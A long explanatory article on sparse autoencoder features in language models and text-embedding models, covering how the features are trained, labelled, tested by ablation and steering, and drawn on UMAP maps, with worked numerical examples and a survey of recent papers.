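# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features with embedding maps, and testing whether the features steer behaviour

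## What a feature, a map and an intervention are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector from inside a language model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal terminology or text in French. Researchers use features to study both language models and the text-embedding models used in search engines. They often draw the features as points on a two-dimensional map to get an overview of what a model represents. They also change a single feature to see how the output changes. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and a feature that looks convincing on a map may have little effect on the output when someone changes it.

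### From text to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer changes it, partly with information from earlier tokens, and the values at a given layer are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities. Activations partway through the stack are intermediate results, so if a researcher changes one, the later layers process the change and may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else.

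A text embedding is a model's final output for a whole sentence or document, a single vector. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces the development of text embeddings from single-word vectors such as Word2Vec, through models such as BERT, in which a word's vector depends on its sentence, to Sentence-BERT and later systems for longer passages. A search engine embeds the query and the documents, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. No further model layers process the query vector, so editing it changes the ranking directly.

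Token activations can also be combined into a document vector. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each document through a "reader" language model, compute SAE features for every token, and keep each feature's highest value in the document. The result is an SAE embedding, which in their case has 65,536 dimensions, most of them labelled. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the documents, because they are studying the text.

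### Superposition

Single coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. If every concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once, the small overlaps between directions cause little interference.

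In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in networks small enough to draw. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, each made of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features packed this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too.

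*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share the single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. *h* is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, this happens on about one input in 400. A purely linear readout recovers at most half the variance of either feature, which is why the SAE's encoder needs a nonlinear step.

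It is less settled how far large models work like this. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. A neuron with several meanings is weak evidence for this on its own because, as Shi and colleagues point out, perpendicular feature directions at an angle to the neuron axes produce the same mixture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward (MLP) blocks form as sparse a set of units as SAE features do. An SAE may still be useful, but its features are estimates and may not be the model's own units.

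### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations *z* from a vector *x*, and a decoder, which computes an approximation x̂ from *z*. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *d*ⱼ is the decoder direction of feature *j*, the thing the SAE adds to its reconstruction when that feature is active. The matrix *W* and the offsets *b* are numbers that training adjusts so as to minimise

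$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct its input with few active features. The researcher chooses λ and the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take a dictionary of five features with *b* = 0. One has the label "France" and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Another, "wine", has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.3, 2.2, 0.7) comes in, and the encoder returns 2 for France, 1 for wine and 0 for the other three. The decoder then computes

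2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8).

The reconstruction error is (0.1, 0, −0.1), with a squared length of 0.02. If λ is 0.01, the activity term adds 0.03 and the loss is 0.05. The example also shows interference. France is active at 2, but projecting the rebuilt vector onto the France direction gives 2.48, because the wine direction overlaps with the France direction by 0.48. The encoder can learn to correct for this because its weights are separate from the decoder directions.

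The SAE above is the ReLU variant. Gao and colleagues use the TopK variant, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It drops the activity penalty, which shrinks all activations. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the Matryoshka variant, which trains nested dictionaries together so that the first features must rebuild the vector without the later ones.

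When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the reconstruction error reduced the model's predictions to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Dictionaries can also contain dead features, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by giving the encoder a better starting point and adding a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of paper abstracts, with 3,072 to 9,216 features in the main ones, and had no dead features at the end of training.

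Feature splitting is harder to spot. In a larger dictionary, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a general punctuation feature. In a related fault, absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some cases it should cover. In an SAE with 300 features, Bussmann and colleagues found one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature did so instead. The label "female words" would still look right to anyone who read only the strongest examples.

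The loss alone can produce the finer features, so they may not reflect finer structure in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a construction with data from two sources, where a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features it has, so that number is not a count of the concepts in the model.

### Ablation and steering

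To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it. Ablation sets its activation to zero. Write φ for the rest of the model, from the edited layer up to the logits. The effect of ablating feature *j* is then

$$\Delta_j = \varphi(\hat{x} - z_j d_j) - \varphi(\hat{x})$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Both terms start from the reconstruction x̂, because a comparison against the original *x* would mix the effect of removing the feature with the reconstruction error. In the example, ablating France leaves (0, 0.6, 0.8). That vector still has a component of 0.48 along the France direction because of the wine feature, so even a correct ablation does not reduce that component to zero.

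Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_j$$

With α = 4, the example vector becomes (3.7, 5.4, 0.7). Researchers can also raise the feature's activation by α inside the SAE and decode. O'Neill and colleagues note that this moves the reconstruction by exactly the same scaled vector, because the decoder only adds up directions. The calculation ends there for a text embedding, but in a language model the later layers process the changed vector and determine how the output changes.

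### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

Suppose that an SAE contains a feature with the label "France". The label could stand for any of these claims:

- **Correlation.** The feature is active on text about Paris, the Loire or French elections, and mostly silent elsewhere. To establish this a researcher runs text through the model and changes nothing.
- **Necessity.** On the prompt "The city of Paris is located in the country of", the model stops answering "France" once the researcher ablates the feature.
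- **Sufficiency.** On a prompt about gardening, the model starts to write about France once the researcher raises the feature.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence of necessity only on a given distribution of inputs, and steering as evidence of sufficiency only in a given context. On other inputs, another feature might compensate for the ablated one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter test of sufficiency, a transplant, in which the researcher takes the component's activation from a run where the information was present and inserts it into a run where it was absent. The transplant uses a value the model really produced, whereas steering often goes well beyond such values.

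Ablating a France feature that passes the correlation test may change nothing, because the model has the same information elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour already tied to it. One reason given is that the model draws on the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one position what was removed at another. Ablation may also change nothing if the feature has split and a separate "Paris" feature carries the answer. Shi and colleagues report a similar case, in which one neuron that detected French text was removed from each of two models. The loss rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. Raising the France feature's activation may also do nothing if the later layers don't use its direction, or use it only together with other features.

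Necessity can hold without the other two. For example, a feature might respond to the words "in the country of", whatever the country. Ablating it would spoil the answer "France", but also the answer "Japan" on a prompt about Tokyo. A researcher who tried only prompts about France would correctly find the feature necessary for those answers. But the feature isn't specific to French topics, and raising it on a gardening prompt would not make the model mention France.

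A push along a feature's direction may be sufficient to raise the logit of "France" even though the feature itself responds to, say, hyphens. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference from "changing these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are *the* mechanism", because other pathways may be equally sufficient. The experiment shows that the direction can control the output, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) therefore measures a feature's use at naturally occurring values separately from its power to steer.

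*Many Are My Names* prefers steering because redundancy does not hide its effects. That is a good reason, but switching to steering also changes the question from whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour to whether it is sufficient.

### What a map can show

An embedding map places features, or documents, on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The usual algorithm, UMAP, is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours near it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published such a map of 4,608 features from two SAEs. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Hussein, Raval and colleagues mapped 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They found that a large share of these features were devoted to programming, and suggest that this reflects the training data.

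The meaning of closeness on such a map depends on how similarity was measured. Features may lie close together because they activate on the same texts or because their decoder directions are similar, and a researcher can compute either similarity without intervening on the model. If the France feature sits between "Belgium" and "wine regions", its position supports the label, but this evidence is correlational and does not show what ablating or steering the feature would do.

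An edit moves the vector along exactly the feature's decoder direction, but features with similar directions can still differ in when they activate, and the later layers can turn similar edits into different outputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests this in a toy model with known features, and treats a match between directions as still needing support from an intervention. In one such toy test, which Shi and colleagues review, 22 features had a near-perfect match in a dictionary, so a map drawn from directions would have put all the matching units in the right place. Yet 2 of those units in a well-trained SAE, and up to 17 in a degraded one, never activated when their feature was present.

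Some maps instead plot measured effects. Hoang and colleagues ablate one feature in many contexts and record the change in the logits each time, which gives one point, Δⱼ, per context. Two points are close together when the ablation changed the logits in similar ways. A tight cluster away from zero would mean that removing a "France" feature has much the same effect whether the prompt is about capitals, tourism or European history. This is causal evidence, but only about removing the feature in the contexts tested. It doesn't show what increasing the feature would do.

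## Training an autoencoder on text embeddings and labelling its features

Two early projects set the pattern for training SAEs on text embeddings. Linus Lee developed Prism at the software company Notion, mostly between December 2023 and February 2024, as groundwork for new ways of reading and editing text. O'Neill and colleagues followed in 2024 with SAEs trained on embeddings of paper abstracts. Both embedded a large collection of texts, trained an SAE on the vectors, checked how often each feature fired, had a language model label the features, and scored the labels. Some later projects use much larger collections and stricter tests of the labels.

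### Collecting the embeddings

Training an SAE leaves the embedding model unchanged. The researcher runs each text through the model, stores the vector, and trains the SAE on the stored vectors. Lee split an English dataset into about 31 million sentences and embedded them with Contra, a custom model that can also turn a vector back into text. O'Neill and colleagues embedded 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and trained separate SAEs on the two subjects.

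The length of the texts matters because each text gets only one vector. Lee's sentences produced features for topics, such as railways, and for wording, including one that fired on sentences starting with the letter "L". The abstracts produced features for scientific subjects, such as the cosmic microwave background, and for what a paper does, such as refuting a theory. Latent Taxonomy, a project with SAEs for the embedding model nomic-embed-text-v1.5, used 500-token chunks of educational web pages. The project's developer suspects, in the notes to PyPI's *LatentSAE*, that chunks this long combine many features and that 100-token chunks would give more specific ones.

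What an SAE learns also depends partly on the collection of text it is trained on. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on five different selections of text and compared them in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the feature directions in one SAE had a close match in the other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15%.

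### Choosing the dictionary size and sparsity

The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary holds and, in a TopK SAE, how many (*k*) may be active on one text. These choices vary widely. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses SimLM, a model for passage search. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses the sentence-embedding model E5-large-v2.

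| Project | Embedding model | Training texts | Features | Active per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | Contra | 31 million sentences | 8 × the embedding's dimensions | varies |
| O'Neill and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small | 272,000 and 153,000 abstracts | 3,072 to 9,216 in the main SAEs | 16 to 64 |
| Latent Taxonomy | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 25 million chunks, later ten times as many | about 25,000 and 100,000 | 64 and 128 |
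| Park and colleagues | SimLM | 8.8 million passages, 0.5 million queries | 32 × the embedding's dimensions | 32 to 128 |
| Shin and Kim | E5-large-v2 | 3.8 million sentences | 12,288 | 32 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 90 million texts | 512 to 131,072 | 32 to 128 |

Allowing more active features reduces the reconstruction error faster than adding features to the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues measured the error on a scale where always guessing the average vector scores 1. With 3,072 features on the astronomy abstracts, raising the number of active features, *k*, from 16 to 128 cut the error from 0.23 to 0.11. Quadrupling the dictionary at *k* = 16 lowered it only to 0.20.

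But individual features become less coherent as *k* rises. Park and colleagues measured this with an intrusion test, which needs no labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 86% of the time at *k* = 32 and 76% at *k* = 128, compared with 10% for random guessing. They also tested search with the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals, using mean reciprocal rank. This gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage comes top, ½ if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. The original embeddings scored 0.411, and the rebuilt ones scored 0.328 at *k* = 32 and 0.371 at *k* = 128. The SAE with the most coherent features therefore lost the most search quality, and its labels describe an embedding noticeably worse than the original.

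There is less agreement about the dictionary size. Lee tried dictionaries of 8 to 64 times the embedding's dimensions and got good results only from the smallest. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large ones. They start from the assumption that an embedding really is a sum of a few underlying features. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of texts that contain feature *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the total of these shares over all features rarer than the *m*-th most common. They prove that, under some conditions on the data and with a suitable *k*, a well-trained SAE with *m* features recovers feature *i* whenever

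$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary size. The common features come first, and a larger dictionary reaches rarer ones.

The theory also predicts that feature splitting should reverse in a large enough dictionary. Suppose the embedding has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for one feature learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it does better by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn all the original directions. Peng and colleagues observed this reversal with a feature for an initial "a" in their SAEs for Gemini embeddings. The feature fired on 96% of the cases that start with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 features, 24% in one of 2,048, and 95% in one of 131,072. The dip disappeared when they raised *k*, the number of active features,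 in the smaller dictionaries to match the largest, so too low a *k* may have caused much of the splitting.

About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. This is good evidence that the features are stable, but a stable feature may still detect the concept in its label poorly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests this in vision models by changing one attribute of an image and checking whether the matching features respond. In those tests, larger dictionaries could make the response worse, and moderate sizes gave the best compromise. Latent Taxonomy's developer tried two values of *k* and was unsure how to measure the difference in quality.

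### How often features fire

If every text has *k* active features out of *n*, the average feature fires on *k*/*n* of the texts. For the smallest of O'Neill and colleagues' main SAEs, this is 16/3,072, or about 1,400 of the 272,000 astronomy abstracts. The median feature can fire far less often than the average. Shin and Kim's settings imply an average of about 10,000 sentences per feature, but their median feature fires on roughly one sentence in 100,000, or fewer than 40 in their whole collection.

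Lee watched a histogram of these frequencies during training, on a logarithmic scale. A tall spike on the left contained features that almost never fired and had no clear meaning. The interpretable features formed a second, smaller bump to its right, and Lee came to see a prominent second bump as one of the best signs of a good SAE. A sparsity penalty that was too strong early in training killed many features, so Lee raised the penalty gradually over the first quarter of the run.

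Park and colleagues found that very common features tend to be abstract and hard to interpret, so they gave these features less weight when describing a passage by its features. A feature that never fires may not have been tested on text that would activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports activating a supposedly dead language-model feature with the help of a description about gaming, derived from the feature's effect on the model's output.

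### Writing and scoring a label

Lee gave GPT-4 the 50 sentences that activated a feature most strongly, together with some that did not activate it, and asked for a label describing the most specific attribute that set the activating sentences apart. GPT-4 then estimated what percentage of each group fitted the label. The label's score is the difference between the two percentages. If "railway and train references" fits 94% of the activating sentences and 2% of the others, it scores 0.92. Subtracting gives low scores to labels that fit almost any sentence. GPT-4 sometimes proposed such labels, like "Coherent, factual English sentences", which might fit 98% of one group and 95% of the other, for a score of 0.03.

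O'Neill and colleagues split the work between two models. GPT-4o, the Interpreter, wrote a label of up to eight words from the five abstracts with the highest activations and some random abstracts with none. GPT-4o-mini, the Predictor, saw only the label and one new abstract at a time. It gave a confidence between −1 (the feature is certainly silent) and +1 (it certainly fires). For each feature it judged three abstracts on which the feature fired and three on which it did not. The score is the Pearson correlation between the confidences *c* and the truth *y*, which is +1 or −1. With three abstracts of each kind, *y* averages zero and the formula becomes

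$$r = \frac{\sum_i c_i y_i}{\sqrt{6 \sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

Suppose the Predictor answers 0.9, 0.7 and −0.2 for the abstracts that activate the feature, and −0.9, −0.8 and −0.3 for the rest. The numerator is 3.4, the mean confidence is −0.1, and the squared deviations add up to 2.82, so *r* = 3.4/√16.92 ≈ 0.83. If the one wrong answer changes from −0.2 to +0.2, the score rises to 0.92. With only six abstracts, a single hesitant answer can move a feature across a cut-off such as 0.9.

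The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astronomy SAEs, depending on their settings, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine-learning SAEs. Scores were higher for smaller dictionaries and smaller *k*, probably because those SAEs learn coarser features that are easier to name. A high average score may therefore just mean that an SAE makes few fine distinctions. The workshop paper *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for SAEs trained on embeddings than for those trained on language-model activations.

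Both projects tested labels on a much more favourable mix of texts than a user would meet. If a feature fires on 1,400 of 272,000 abstracts, and its label fits 90% of those and 5% of the rest, Lee's method would give a score of 0.85. But the label would also fit about 13,500 abstracts that don't activate the feature, so fewer than one in ten of the abstracts it fits would activate it. This matters because people use the labels to find texts. For example, enjalot's *Tour the Latent Estate* describes how a user of the document explorer Latent Scope can filter a collection of jokes by the feature "cattle and bovine animals".

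A high score shows that someone who knows the label can predict the feature's activation on texts like those in the test. This evidence is correlational and doesn't show whether the feature affects the search results. Park and colleagues ran a test a little closer to the model's behaviour. They gave people a query, two passages and the labels of the active features, and asked which passage SimLM would rank higher. People were right in 90% to 94% of cases. But they could also read the passages, so it is hard to say how much the labels helped, and the experiment did not alter any feature.

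### How labels go wrong

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, and Shin and Kim all had features labelled from the texts that activated them most strongly. Lee acknowledged the risk that a feature may stand for several things and the labeller may see only one of them. Peng and colleagues describe a feature from an SAE with 4,096 features that fires on texts about mathematical transforms, texts about electrical transformers, and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons in the Transformers franchise. If the strongest examples happened to be mathematical, "mathematical transformations" would look like an excellent label. In the larger SAE, with 131,072 features, the franchise and the electrical device have separate features.

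Shin and Kim let their labeller, GPT-4o-mini, answer "Unlabelable" when the top sentences had nothing in common. This prevents some invented labels, but sentences can have something in common other than a topic. One of their features fires on the football club Ajax, a ship called HMS Ajax and the hero of the Trojan War. Another has the label "Rosetta & Rose Entities", and its examples include translation software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont Elementary. That label sounds like a subject, but the sentences mostly have spelling in common. Shin and Kim did not score their labels, so we can't tell from their examples how common this is.

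*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) proposes a direct test for labels that describe a feature by its meaning. The researchers take sentences on which such a feature fires and check whether it also fires on an English paraphrase, a Russian translation, and Serbian translations in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A feature that tracks a subject should fire on all of them. Serbian is a good choice because the script can change while the language and wording stay the same.

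Labels can also be roughly right but too broad. *FADE* (2025) describes SAE features whose labels were so general that text written to match them did not reliably activate the feature. An ordinary score based on activations can miss this fault. The dataset used for labelling may also lack the relevant pattern. One dataset in *FADE* omitted "new line", so no labeller could have proposed it from those examples.

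Another mistake is to test a label on the same examples used to write it. Lee appears to have done this, since Prism's published data format holds only one set of strongly activating sentences per feature. A label written from 50 sentences will usually fit them, and this test leaves out the feature's weaker activations. O'Neill and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by drawing the Predictor's abstracts at random from all those that activated the feature.

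The scoring model also affects the result. When O'Neill and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo as the Predictor on 50 features, the correlations fell considerably, and it made little difference which model had written the labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automatic label scores to choices in the pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the evaluation data that let a scorer make its predictions without the explanation. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* reports scores close to chance and concludes that either the labelling methods or the benchmarks were "somewhat broken".

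Human review helps, but it is slow. In *DECODE* (2026), each expert sorted 85 to 106 features by hand into five diagnostic categories, and a classifier extended that expert's judgements to the rest of an SAE's 16,384 features. The hand judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 against a reference set, where 1 is perfect, while the extended ones scored 0.23 to 0.29. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary features, because the reference set contains an unusual number of difficult ones. The experts also recognised faulty features that an automatic baseline had accepted as valid.

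### Stricter tests

Some researchers now design their tests to catch known labelling failures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for language-model activations rather than text embeddings. The labelling model is given up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, so a second meaning at low activations might show up. The test examples come from separate articles and include up to 50 on which the feature fires, again from the whole range, and 50 random ones on which it doesn't. A harder set uses examples on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. A label like "food" might pass the random test for a feature about potatoes, but it should do badly when the silent examples are about rice. Two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the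 other's.

*From Input to Output* (2026) scores each label on how well it covers the texts that activate the feature and how well it excludes borderline texts that don't. Both scores must reach 0.8 for the label to pass. A label with perfect coverage that excludes only 70% of the borderline texts fails, even though the harmonic mean of its scores is 0.82. The method also describes how the feature influences what the model writes and scores that description separately, so predicting activation perfectly doesn't raise the output score.

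## Drawing a map of features and checking it

A label describes one feature, and an SAE may have tens of thousands. Researchers draw maps to see how the features relate, and to find ones they would not have thought to search for. Before drawing a map, they have to decide what makes two features similar, because two features can be neighbours under one definition and far apart under another.

### What to compare

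Most feature maps compare features by their decoder directions, their labels or their co-activation, which is how often two features fire on the same text. Researchers usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. To compare labels, they run each one through a text-embedding model and compare the resulting vectors.

Suppose an SAE has a feature for Monday and another for Thursday. Their labels, "mentions of Monday" and "mentions of Thursday", might have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so a label map would put them side by side. Their decoder directions could still be almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.1, so a direction map might put them far apart. Now suppose each feature fires on 200 of 10,000 sentences, and they fire together on 10, which is only 5% of the Monday sentences. If a feature for meeting schedules fires on half of the Monday sentences, a co-activation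 map would probably put the Monday feature next to the meeting feature.

Maps of features based on their directions, co-activations or labels would all be accurate. The direction map groups features that push the model's vector in similar ways. The co-activation map depends on the texts the researcher ran through the model. The label map depends on the labeller, so two features with the same wrong label would end up together. A researcher could also map the measured effects of ablating each feature, but this takes an experiment for every point.

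Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mapped the SAE features of models that detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They first scaled every decoder direction to the same length, so that only the angles between features affected the map. Without this step, an unusually long direction could look isolated even if it pointed the same way as many others.

### How UMAP draws the map

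UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays that graph out in two dimensions. McInnes, Healy and Melville derive the method from topology in *UMAP* (2018), but the calculation is fairly simple.

For each feature *i*, UMAP finds the *k* nearest features in the original space. The researcher chooses *k*, and the standard software uses 15 by default. UMAP then gives each neighbour *j* a weight based on its distance *d*ᵢⱼ:

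$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets σᵢ so that the *k* weights add up to log₂ *k*. With *k* = 4 and neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 2.

The link between two features may have a different weight in each direction, because each feature has its own ρ and σ. UMAP combines the weights *a* and *b* into *a* + *b* − *ab*, so weights of 0.5 and 0.25 become 0.625. If only one of the two features has the other as a neighbour, the link keeps that one weight.

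The layout starts from a rough arrangement computed from the graph. UMAP then moves the points in many small steps. It pulls linked points together, more often if the link has a high weight, and after each pull it pushes one of the two points away from a few others chosen at random. The steps get smaller until the points settle. This procedure approximately minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

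where *v*ᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer the two points are in the drawing. The first term penalises drawing neighbours far apart, and the second penalises drawing other points close together. A further setting, min-dist, controls how tightly the points can pack. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially a matter of appearance.

### What the drawing loses

A UMAP map doesn't show density because of how UMAP sets these weights. If a feature in a sparser part of the space has neighbours twice as far away as in the example, at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, UMAP doubles σ and gives them the same weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The two neighbourhoods then look about equally crowded on the map.

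Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Two features that are not neighbours have a weight of zero however far apart they are, so there is almost no information about how far apart to put them in the layout. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of UMAP's inventors, therefore advises leaving tick marks off the axes so that readers are less tempted to measure distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) gives the same warning about cluster sizes.

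UMAP can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a feature's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.02. UMAP subtracts the smallest distance and rescales the rest, so the weights are again 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, as if the first neighbour were much closer than the fourth. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) demonstrates this by replacing measurements of gene activity in single cells with an impostor dataset in which all points are almost equally far apart. UMAP drew much the same clusters for both datasets, although the clusters' positions changed. This matters particularly for maps of decoder directions, because most pairs of features in a large dictionary are probably close to perpendicular and so about equally far apart.

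UMAP can also separate similar points. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that it put handwritten 4s and 1s far apart, even though some images of the two digits are very similar. A small *k* can make random noise look structured, as McInnes and colleagues show with points scattered uniformly at random through a cube.

De Bodt and colleagues measured the distortion on text embeddings. They took about 486,000 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and mapped them with several methods. For each paragraph, they checked how many of its 10 nearest neighbours in the original space were also among its 10 nearest on the map. They also computed the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the map.

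| Method | Aims to keep | Neighbours kept | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | the directions of greatest variation | under 0.5% | 0.32 |
| Multidimensional scaling | all distances | under 0.5% | 0.63 |
| t-SNE | nearest neighbours | 26% | 0.27 |
| UMAP | nearest neighbours | 8% | 0.23 |

The UMAP map kept fewer than one in ten of a paragraph's closest neighbours among its closest. This is still almost 4,000 times better than a random arrangement, which would keep about 0.002%. The clusters also made sense, with separate ones for topics such as video games and mathematics.

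Biologists disagree about how much such numbers matter. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that UMAP maps of cells are arbitrary. As evidence, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and the elephant did as well as UMAP or better on their measures of distance. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result and added measures based on neighbours. UMAP kept fewer than 40% of each cell's exact neighbours, but guessing a cell's type from its neighbours on the UMAP map was right more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant.

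Both sides advise against using the maps for calculations. Lause and colleagues defend them as a way to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data.

If feature maps behave the same way, a region full of food features probably reflects a real grouping, but the point drawn closest to the France feature may well not be its actual nearest neighbour.

### Three feature maps

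Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) presented an interactive UMAP map of features from a middle layer of Meta's Llama model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained the SAE on chat data. The map had clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, and the sounds and characters in words. Features for special formatting tokens, and for text that recurs in every chat, were isolated or in small groups away from the centre.

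Goodfire suggested two explanations for the isolated features. The model's vectors for special tokens are often very large, so their features might be large too, which would place them far from the others. Or the model and the SAE may have memorised text they saw so often. The first explanation works only if the map took length into account, and the post doesn't specify what Goodfire compared. The map was also incomplete, because Goodfire had removed about 3.5% of the features as harmful or dead.

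Some clusters contained features whose labels described slightly different types of behaviour. Goodfire had not yet verified that these features had distinct effects. The map alone could not show whether they did, and neither could the company's steering example, which was about talking like a pirate. By February 2026, Goodfire had retired the demo and the accompanying programming interface.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps features by their text labels. Its system, Concept Explorer, covers 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. Marcílio-Jr and Eler searched 1.7 million sentences for the 16 examples that activated each feature most strongly, had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature, and embedded the descriptions with nomic-embed-text-v1.5. A single map of so many points is cluttered, so they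 used HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP that draws a coarse map first and more detailed ones on request.

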